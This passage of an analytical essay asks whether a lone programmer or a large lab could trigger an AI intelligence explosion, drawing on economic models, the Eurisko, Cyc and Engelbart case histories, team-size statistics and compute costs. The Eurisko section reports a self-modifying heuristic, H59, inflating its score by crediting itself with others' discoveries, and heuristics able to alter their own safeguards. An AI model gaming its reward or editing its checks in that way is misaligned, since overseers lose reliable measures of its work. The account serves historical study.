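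Neither condition depends on how many chips or people a project has, so in principle a programmer could set off an explosion on a single machine, though Tadepalli does not draw this conclusion. But in the model, a project's research output at any moment can't exceed that of its human researchers plus the AI researchers that its chips can run. A programmer whose machine does the work of three people can do at most the work of four, while a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and chips that do the work of 300,000 more can do the work of up to 301,000.

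More efficient software raises the programmer's limit of four, but a more capable AI doesn't. If efficiency improves at Tadepalli's central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the programmer's machine would match the laboratory's present AI workforce in about twelve and a half years, but the laboratory would have had the same improvements by then.

The programmer also has to do every task that AI can't. With Tadepalli's central figures, if AI could do 90% of research tasks and compute were unlimited, a project could produce at most about 370 times as much as its human staff could alone. At that limit, one person could do the work of about 370 researchers, and 1,000 people could do the work of about 370,000.

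Tadepalli's model counts only inference compute and leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes a project with few chips look stronger than it would be. AI also never takes over research completely in the model, so the model doesn't cover what a programmer would gain from an AI that needed no human help.

### Winning the race with few chips

Ord discusses another recent model, which gives a direct estimate of how far behind a small project would fall. It assumes that AI does all the research and that experiments need no separate compute. Software efficiency then improves at a speed proportional to C^λ × A^(φ + λ), where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers and the other symbols have the same meaning as in Whitfill and Wu's model. Ord uses it to study the shape of the growth rather than to compare projects.

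C affects the speed of improvement but not the exponent on A, so the programmer's software improves along the same curve as the laboratory's, only more slowly. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory with 100,000 times the programmer's compute moves along the curve 316 times as fast. An explosion that took the laboratory one year would take the programmer 316 years, starting from the same software. If heavy duplication of work lowered λ to 0.2, it would take the programmer ten years.

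The equation treats progress as continuous, so it ignores the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the program that gives a model its instructions and tools) in seconds, but training a new model from scratch takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

A programmer can complete the shortest improvement loops almost as quickly as a laboratory can. Ord expects those loops to stop producing improvements soon if the model inside them stays the same. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected improvements of this kind, made after the main training run, each helped as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Those gains are large and cost little, but they are far short of 100,000-fold.

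A shortage of chips causes the longest delays in the longer loop. If a laboratory trains a successor in three days on 10,000 chips, the same run on ten chips takes more than eight years. The programmer would have to find a design that learns with far less computation, or wait for somebody else to release a better model.

Ord also thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten generation times without limit. If a test takes a minimum time no matter how many chips run it, a laboratory can't speed it up by spending more money, though it can still run many such tests at once.

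### Algorithms that need scale

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from AI tools over a period in which Claude models gained 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

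Their threshold assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally, but much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Tadepalli reports measurements by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of that gain was independent of the size of the run.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues illustrates the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is now the AI's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose a programmer has a T of 10, a laboratory has a T of 1,000,000, and both have algorithms of quality 1,000. The programmer's AI scores 100 and the laboratory's scores a billion. The laboratory has 100,000 times the compute but ten million times the capability, and better algorithms would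 not raise the programmer's score.

The appendix also offers an explanation that is much more favourable to small projects. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If they had expected compute to stay scarce, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as some university groups do. If this explanation is right, such methods are a neglected area that a lone programmer could search, and Byrnes expects the decisive discovery there. The area would not stay neglected if a laboratory told its AI researchers to improve themselves on fixed compute.

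Extra money may also be less useful to a laboratory than the simple formulas imply. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made almost no further gains after spending a few thousand dollars per run. On problems like that, a lone programmer could afford most of the improvements the agents found.

Unlike a programmer working in secret, a company can earn money from its AI and spend it on more chips, which can in turn increase its earnings. Cunningham and colleagues say that this loop is already running and could drive an acceleration even if AI had little effect on the wider economy.

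### When AI improves the chips as well

In the software loop, the programmer at least owns everything the loop needs. Davidson and colleagues describe two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots make more of them. They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual, then chip research, and chip production last. Adding the loops in that order gives three types of intelligence explosion:

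| Type | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make enough new chips | About 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10^23-fold |

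Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

Unlike new software, a new chip design can't be used until a factory makes the chip. A lone programmer would have to persuade a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC to make it, then pay for enough copies to matter. Experienced engineers also pass on much of the necessary knowledge directly to apprentices, and it never appears in papers an outsider could read. Testing a design requires laboratories and machinery, and increasing the number of chips also requires factories, mines and power stations.

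The hardware loops also matter most when conditions are worst for a lone programmer. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, a software explosion soon reaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst, then progress slows, and slower explosions driven by hardware follow. A programmer who had started the burst would have much better software but the same few chips, and the next stage would depend on the chip industry.

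Even in a software explosion, Davidson and colleagues expect the advantage to go to whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms, and they think a single company could pull far ahead. No company would have everything it needed for the hardware loops. An AI-technology explosion would depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy companies in many more countries.

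## Case histories: Eurisko, Cyc and Engelbart's laboratory

Economic models describe a self-improvement loop with a few numbers, while three real projects show in more detail how such a loop works and where it can stall. Eurisko was a program that could change its own rules, and was largely the work of the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lenat then moved to Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory built tools to help its own team build better tools.

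No past project has produced an intelligence explosion, and that would be true whether the next attempt had a good or a poor chance of success, so these three failures are weak evidence about its chances. Hanson and Yudkowsky also chose these cases to argue over, and nobody has a full list of similar projects to compare them with. The three projects differ in method, period and hardware as well as size, so we can't use them to determine whether a small team does better than a large one.

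### How Eurisko's rules changed one another

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. Johnson (1984) explains in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. By combining and altering its concepts, AM reached arithmetic and then prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

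AM's heuristics suited sets but not the number theory it had moved into. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise attribute AM's limit to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for each new field. Lenat decided to let the next program work on its own heuristics too.

Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots. These included when the heuristic might apply, what it did, who or what had created it, and its "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic that could alter records could therefore alter heuristics, including those that made the alterations. The program picked a topic, took the most promising task on that topic's list, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant and recorded what happened.

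*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program learned from a mistake in generalising one of its own heuristics. The heuristic, H12, had worked many times, and Eurisko had another heuristic for generalising anything with such a record. A third made a copy of H12 in which the conditions for considering it were joined by "or" instead of "and". The copy was considered much more often but was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which stayed permanently, was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

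Lenat took years to make such changes work. In early versions, many heuristics contained more than a page of Lisp code, and almost any alteration made them useless. He gradually divided the code among more kinds of slot, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Small alterations then often produced something sensible. Eurisko also defined new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

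### Two tournament wins

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. Players chose about 50 features for each ship and could have up to 100 ships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules and gave the program a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to derive design rules from the differences between winner and loser. It ran about 10,000 battles before the national tournament in July 1981.

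The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. A general rule from the first year, to choose nearly extreme designs, was still useful. Johnson reports that the final rules came out only about a week before the contest, too little time for the program to have found a winning fleet in 1981. Eurisko's earlier work had therefore made its next task quicker. The organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won a third time,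 and he withdrew.

Many of the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that few of the discoveries would apply to real naval design. The game suited the program because a simulation could test any idea within half an hour, and people had hardly explored the possible designs. Few problems in building a better AI have such complete rules.

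### How much of it was Lenat

Lenat divided the credit for the first win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the unusual designs. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the scores of those he liked. By the time of the 1983 paper, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours on Traveller, which at that rate means about a hundred rounds of human correction. More computers would have produced more designs, but Lenat would still have had to judge them.

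Lenat also had more support than a programmer working at home. Xerox and Stanford provided the computers, and Xerox and two US military research agencies funded the work. He wrote the language underlying Eurisko with two colleagues, and two senior researchers helped him condense AM's 243 heuristics into 50.

Lenat worked with outside experts on three-dimensional computer chips, a project he describes with Sutherland and Gibbons in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. Gibbons, an electronics professor at Stanford, soon saw that the program was working with units too small for the task, and the team switched to larger ones. The project used about ten times as much machine time as Traveller, and about one in every 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. Eurisko is good evidence that one person can invent an unusual self-modifying program, but it still depended on a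 large institution's equipment and other people's expertise.

### The rule that claimed credit

One of Eurisko's first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited and watched it closely to find out why it scored so high. He found that H59 did nothing useful, but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture with a high score.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any safeguard in code they could access. Lenat eventually stopped them from changing a small part of the program. A self-improving program needs a measure of success that it can't alter. Eurisko had one for its fleets, which had to win simulated battles, but at first it had none for its heuristics. Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the machine had written. The program happened to delete that one among the first, which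 ended the problem.

Other attempts at self-modification mostly failed. Lenat had written Eurisko's control program so that Eurisko could change it, but every change caused bugs. Eurisko had some success with ordinary code. In one case it found that adding a quick equality test before a slower one saved time. This exposed a fault in the Lisp system that somebody then fixed, so the speed-up could happen only once. In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

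### Why the improvement levelled off

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He explained its failure to take off with an example about compilers, which is included in his collected debate with Hanson. A program that speeds up other programs works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. The extra speed lets it find a few more improvements, which bring the total to 24%, then 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 25%. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko's changes similarly led to too few further changes, because the program altered its rules either blindly or by following simple procedures. It lacked what he called "insight", abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

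Lenat came to think that Eurisko knew too little. According to Hanson, he concluded that researchers overrated the design of AI systems, which learned slowly mainly because they started with so little knowledge. His 1983 paper puts more weight on finding a good language for the rules. It also describes the program more hopefully than Yudkowsky does, reporting growing success and giving no measurements that show self-improvement slowing. The evidence that Eurisko levelled off is therefore mostly Yudkowsky's later description and Lenat's move to another project.

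One gifted programmer might be enough if Eurisko lacked a deep insight, but if it lacked millions of ordinary facts, someone would have to pay a staff to enter them.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply the facts. In its database, a statement such as "Bob works as an engineer" is stored as a link between two entries, and a separate program draws conclusions from chains of these links. The plan was for staff to enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Recursive self-improvement would therefore come after a great deal of human labour.

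In a 1993 article quoted in the debate, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called Cyc an engineering project, not an experiment to test a hypothesis. They considered content the main obstacle to AI, and changed the software only when new knowledge would not fit. Hanson found this approach reasonable and thought Cyc had collected a database of spectacular size and range. He expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed.

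Yudkowsky thought almost none of what Cyc contained was knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI system with a random string of letters and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics, because the English names had meaning only for the people reading them. Hanson replied that the same treatment would also leave a person unable to hold a conversation, though he conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have too little knowledge or keep it in the wrong form.

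Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post scoring the debate's predictions, reports that the company behind Cyc claims it contains 25 million statements and 40,000 types of relation. The company still appeared to have customers, and advertised that they could check how Cyc reached its conclusions. But machine learning had overtaken Cyc at almost everything, and the leading AI systems did not need its database.

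Cyc shows that an organisation can spend decades on an unproductive method, so staff and money don't guarantee success. But its failure gives little support to the idea that a lone programmer could succeed. Lenat was right that an AI system needs a great deal of knowledge, but the developers of language models supplied it by training them on existing text, which cost more than any individual could afford.

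### Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart's laboratory was Hanson's real-life example of UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. In 1968, his team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the results, which included the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents like those of the later web. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

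Hanson considered Engelbart's laboratory a nearly ideal candidate for a local takeoff, because the team had the most powerful invention of the century, understood very early what people would use it for, and worked together for years on tools for making tools. But the team never became exceptionally productive, even at improving those tools. In his view, this was because the thousands of small insights it needed usually come from a large community. Since a skilled team with such a lead could not pull far ahead of everyone else, he saw little reason to expect that a small group of AI systems would.

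Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did not help with the part of the work that mattered. For example, moving paragraphs around on a computer does nothing to help a writer think of a good argument. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into using the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Yudkowsky also suspected that Engelbart had pictured users as able as himself. He admitted that he was inferring a great deal from a single paper.

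Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong measure, since most of it doesn't produce better tools. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, the outcome might have been very different.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most of the laboratory's progress had to come from outside. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to the total. If the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people, and the team's tools bring successive gains of 50%, 10% and 1%, the team becomes about 1.7 times as productive but still does only about a six-hundredth as much as everyone else. The same arithmetic applies to a lone programmer who relies on open-weight models and published research. Yudkowsky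 thinks the arithmetic changes only when the tool is itself a mind that can take over the outsiders' work.

On either account, good tools were not enough to put a small team far ahead of the rest of the world. Both accounts include little about the loss of funding, which ended the attempt after about a decade. A better-funded laboratory would have had longer to improve its tools.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

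To judge who predicted better, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* asks whose views would have left a reader less surprised by the following 15 years. It finds five predictions fairly easy to call:

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Closer, according to the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or computer copies of human brains come first? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
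| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs became more alike | No | Hanson |
| Would advances in one AI project help others? | Yes | Seldom | Hanson |
| What would drive progress? | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Mainly algorithms | Hanson |

Overall, the post puts Hanson slightly ahead. It counts the last question heavily against Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Somebody may still find such a program, but in the meantime AI has advanced mostly because developers used vastly more computing power, which someone who shared his view would not have expected.

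Several commenters disagreed with the scoring. One thought that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge, and that companies mostly trained each new model from scratch. Others replied that researchers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, if the models share their early training. Hobbyists were also training small open-weight models on text produced by GPT-4.

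Another objection was that a good algorithm would have been more useful than hardware. The commenter thought researchers in 2008 would have made faster progress if they had been sent a description of the Transformer than if they had been sent a large supply of modern chips. Somebody else disagreed, estimating that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times as efficient, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold.

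The post leaves open how much AI needs knowledge that people have built up. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed human Go players without studying any of their games. But language models, which are far more general, depend on human writing. One commenter thought their breadth counted against Hanson, who had expected different skills to need separate engineering.

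Perhaps the most balanced verdict came from a commenter who gave Yudkowsky the advantage on very general designs and on human-level AI arriving soon, and Hanson the advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Hanson's points bear most directly on who could start an intelligence explosion, and they favour a large organisation.

A critic of this view replied that if money were decisive, the richest companies and governments would control all the best models. In 2023, a technology company with the right researchers could usually raise enough money to come close to the leaders. So expertise still mattered a great deal, but a company also needed far more money than an individual could provide.

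## Statistics on team size and breakthroughs

Three projects are too few to show whether small teams are usually more inventive than large ones. Databases of papers, patents and software cover tens of millions of projects, though researchers disagree about how to recognise a breakthrough in them.

### Why teams have grown

In 2007, the economist Benjamin Jones, with Brian Uzzi and Stefan Wuchty, counted the people named on each of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Their study, which Kellogg School of Management's *Faculty Biographies* summarises, found that teams were producing a growing share of research in almost every field. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 in 45 years. Even in mathematics, which many people think of as solitary work, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

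Teams' papers also received more citations (mentions in the reference lists of later papers), and their lead was growing. In the 1950s, a scientist working alone was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. In the patent data, which began in 1975, lone inventors never had the advantage that solo scientists had in the 1950s. These figures support Hallquist's suspicion that people overrate lone geniuses, at least for recent decades.

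Jones attributes the growth of teams to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. According to Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, researchers have responded by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. Someone who knows only one part of a problem needs colleagues who know the others. The burden may be lighter for a programmer who can ask a language model about unfamiliar fields, but the papers and patents in these studies date from before researchers could do that.

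### The disruption index

Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that starts a new line of research from one that completes an old one. For example, a 1987 physics paper on self-organised criticality and a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation received similar numbers of citations. Most later papers that cited the 1987 paper did not cite the work it had built on. Those that cited the 1995 paper almost always cited older work too, including the papers by Bose and Einstein that had predicted the effect.

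The disruption index turns this difference into a score:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. The score runs from −1, for a work that only develops earlier ideas, to 1, for a work that completely replaces them. The 1987 paper scores 0.86 and the 1995 paper −0.58.

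Suppose a paper has two references and eight later papers cite it. Six of them cite neither reference (F = 6), and the other two each cite one of the references as well (B = 2). Four more papers cite one of the references but not the paper itself (R = 4). The score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4), or 0.33, so the paper counts as moderately disruptive.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Scores fell steadily as teams grew. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors, although the ten-author papers were more likely to be very highly cited. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), compared papers by the same scientist in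 teams of different sizes and still found about two thirds of the effect. The effect therefore did not come mainly from different kinds of people choosing to work alone.

Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and other researchers took longer to notice their work. Such a delay would help a lone programmer who has to finish before the large laboratories notice. When a small team's work succeeded, large teams often built on it later, as the company and the state laboratory did with the Lisbon student's method.

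The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, with engineering and computer science the consistent exceptions. Researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences, but the database covered only journals. The study is therefore least informative about computer science, the field most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### How longer reference lists lower the score

The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that such growth pushes disruption scores towards zero whatever the papers contain. They criticise other researchers' comparison of Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, which scores 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scores −0.017. The DNA paper had two authors and six references. The genome paper had more than 200 authors, but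 also 452 references.

When Petersen and colleagues allowed for such differences in 7.8 million articles, the effect of team size was tiny, and it favoured larger teams once a paper had eight or more authors. They also objected to the 2019 study's use of percentiles, because most scores lie so close to zero that a very small difference can move a paper past millions of others.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted only citations from the first five years after publication. With that limit, Lin and colleagues also found an advantage for larger teams. With ten or more years of citations, the advantage of small teams returned, even after accounting for the length of reference lists. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, then ran a large set of plausible statistical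 models instead of choosing one. They found a consistent advantage for small teams, but it was so small that they questioned whether it mattered in practice.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) reversed the result for scientific papers. Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references, which lowers the index in two ways. With a longer reference list, a later paper that cites the work is more likely to cite something on the list too, which moves it from F to B. More later papers also cite something on the list without citing the work, which raises R.

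The invented paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it has six references instead of two, and each new reference, like the old ones, is cited by one of the eight papers that cite the invented paper and by two papers that don't.

| References | F | B | R | Disruption index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 12 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

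The same eight papers cite it in both cases, but the longer reference list changes its classification from disruptive to developing. To check for this effect, Huang and Xie randomly shuffled the citations in their database, which removed any real disruption. Scores still fell with longer reference lists, by about 85% as much as in the original data.

Huang and Xie's first correction, reference balancing, removes the difference in list lengths. They deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until those papers had the same mix of list lengths as single-author papers, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored higher for every citation period they tried, from 2 to 30 years. This weakens Lin and colleagues' explanation that the critics had stopped counting citations too soon. But deleting references also changes which earlier works a paper appears to build on, so Huang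 and Xie treat the exercise as a check on the index, not as proof that adding people makes research more disruptive.

Their second correction is the one-reference index, which is the average of the scores calculated separately for each reference. For any one reference in the invented paper, seven later papers cite the paper without that reference, one cites both and two cite only the reference. The score is (7 − 1) / 10, or 0.60, however many such references there are. The average index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The rise appears in four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

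Huang and Xie tested both indexes on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. Given a random recognised paper and a random ordinary one, the one-reference index ranks the recognised paper higher 94–98% of the time, depending on the list. The old index does so 26–79% of the time, and does worse than chance on two lists.

However, the one-reference index may partly measure popularity. If ten times as many papers cited the invented paper in the same proportions, while the number citing each reference alone stayed at two, the invented paper's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. Prizewinning papers and papers by large teams tend to be cited often, so popularity could explain some of the index's success on the lists and some of the advantage it gives to large teams.

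Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. The 2019 study had reported the opposite, that Nobel-winning papers come disproportionately often from small teams. Huang and Xie's matching makes their comparison fairer, but a few enormous collaborations can distort an average. Their list contains 468 eligible Nobel papers, and in a group that size, a single paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average by about two.

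For scientific papers, the 2019 finding is now only weak evidence that a small team is more likely to make the decisive discovery. But a typical prizewinning team has six or seven people, which is much closer in size to a lone programmer than to a company with thousands of staff.

### Patents and software

Huang and Xie limit their conclusion to scientific publications. Data on patents and software are more relevant to this question, because someone who builds a self-improving AI may never write a paper about it.

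The result for patents depends on whose citations researchers count. Wu and colleagues used the applicants' citations, arguing that patent examiners mostly cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on. In their 2017 version, they compared the two kinds of citation for patents from 2009. Larger teams were less disruptive when measured by applicants' citations but more disruptive when measured by examiners'. Petersen and colleagues add that the number of patents and citations has grown over time, which lowers disruption scores for patents as it does for papers.

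Lin and Wu avoided the index by looking for patents that were the first to receive a new technology code, the label that patent offices use to classify inventions. Of 6.6 million patents, 1.9% introduced a new code, and the share fell as teams grew. The correlation with team size was only −0.03, so team size accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation. In a similar test on 88 million papers, pairs of authors were the most likely to introduce a new concept, and the correlation was −0.002. Small teams may therefore have a real advantage at introducing new kinds of technology, but team size is almost useless for predicting whether a particular patent will do so.

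The evidence on software is weaker. Wu and colleagues used GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and treated copying another project's code to build on it as a citation. Only 26,900 of the 16 million projects were connected in this way and could receive a score. Of those, 69% had the highest possible score of 1, so the index could not distinguish between them.

Wu and colleagues' citation counts may also have penalised large software teams. They counted as a team's "references" every project that any core member had copied while working on the team's own code, so teams with more core members would tend to have longer lists. Huang and Xie found the same bias in papers. The 2019 result for software needs a similar correction before it can count in favour of lone programmers.

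### One extreme success

Starting an intelligence explosion would take only one success, so averages could be misleading. Lone inventors might do no better than teams on average and still produce most of the breakthroughs if their results varied more. Suppose the quality of inventions follows a bell curve with an average of 100 for both teams and individuals, but a standard deviation of 15 for teams and 20 for individuals. About one in 32,000 team inventions would have a quality of 160 or more, compared with about one in 740 individual inventions.

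*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, by Singh and Fleming (2010), argues against the idea that people working alone produce more breakthroughs. Singh and Fleming suggest that collaboration makes very poor outcomes rarer, because several people reject bad ideas more rigorously, and extreme successes more common, because they have more ideas to combine. Huang and Xie's data fit the claim about poor outcomes, since 39% of single-author papers never received a citation, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors.

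Individuals could still produce most of the breakthroughs if there were enough of them. If a team paper is 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to become extremely influential, solo papers would have to outnumber team papers by more than 6.3 to 1. In Huang and Xie's database, team papers outnumber solo papers by more than three to one. Nobody knows the ratio for attempts to build better AI, since a programmer who tries something at home and fails has little reason to publish it.

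Whether teams have an advantage also depends on the kind of invention. *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* compares utility patents, which cover how a product works, with design patents, which cover how it looks, using data from 1985 to 2009. Lone inventors were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough among utility patents, but not among design patents. The proposed explanation is that a design is hard to divide into parts that different people can work on. Lone inventors were also at less of a disadvantage on utility inventions that were hard to divide, because teams had more trouble coordinating their work on them.

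If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a fairly simple core, the missing algorithm may be an invention of this indivisible kind, but a team can divide the work if Hanson is right that improving intelligence means improving thousands of modules. The patent study also found that lone inventors who had previously collaborated could outperform teams on inventions that were hard to divide. A researcher who leaves a frontier laboratory to work alone would fit that description better than a self-taught programmer.

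### What an author count leaves out

An author count doesn't show whether a team of six works inside a frontier laboratory or is a group of friends sharing a rented machine. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that the institution behind a team matters. Among papers that acknowledged funding from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Funders may prefer safer projects, or researchers may feel bound to the plan they proposed. This finding relies on the old index, so the length of reference lists may have affected it too.

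The range of team sizes is also narrow. Teams of ten or fewer produced 98% of the papers and 99% of the patents Wu and colleagues analysed. Most of the evidence therefore compares one person with several, but the dispute is over whether an intelligence explosion would come from a few people or from a company of hundreds or thousands. An author count leaves out any AI agents the authors direct.

No dataset contains an intelligence explosion, and if the disruption index takes ten years of citations to settle, it could not identify one in time. The datasets also don't record how much computing power each discovery took, so they can't show which ones a person with one rented machine could have made.

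## How much computing power AI's key inventions needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power it took to develop methods behind today's models, which databases of papers and patents don't record. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI down by restricting access to chips. His estimates also help show which of these methods one person could have afforded to invent.

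### Thirty-six methods

Barnett started with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 methods that these models and their predecessors used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He then consulted the paper that introduced each method.

Where the paper gave enough information, he estimated total operations by adding up the compute for every model the authors trained, including those trained only to compare variants. He also estimated hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the authors' chips could perform. Someone with few chips can perform many operations by waiting longer, but needs 500 chips to test a way of splitting a model across 500 chips.

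The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight P100s, an older type of Nvidia chip. One H100, a newer Nvidia chip, has about twelve times the capacity of that machine. H100s are also fairly cheap to rent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) cites a price from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip per hour.

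The table uses that price to estimate the cost of repeating the experiments in six of the papers. The estimates assume that an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Method | Year | Operations | Time on eight H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into reusable pieces) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes | $19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours | $83 |
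| FlashAttention (speeds up a central step of the Transformer) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2 days | $1,300 |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when a model runs) | 2023 | 2 × 10^21 | 7 days | $4,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (balance model size against training text) | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 year | $220,000 |
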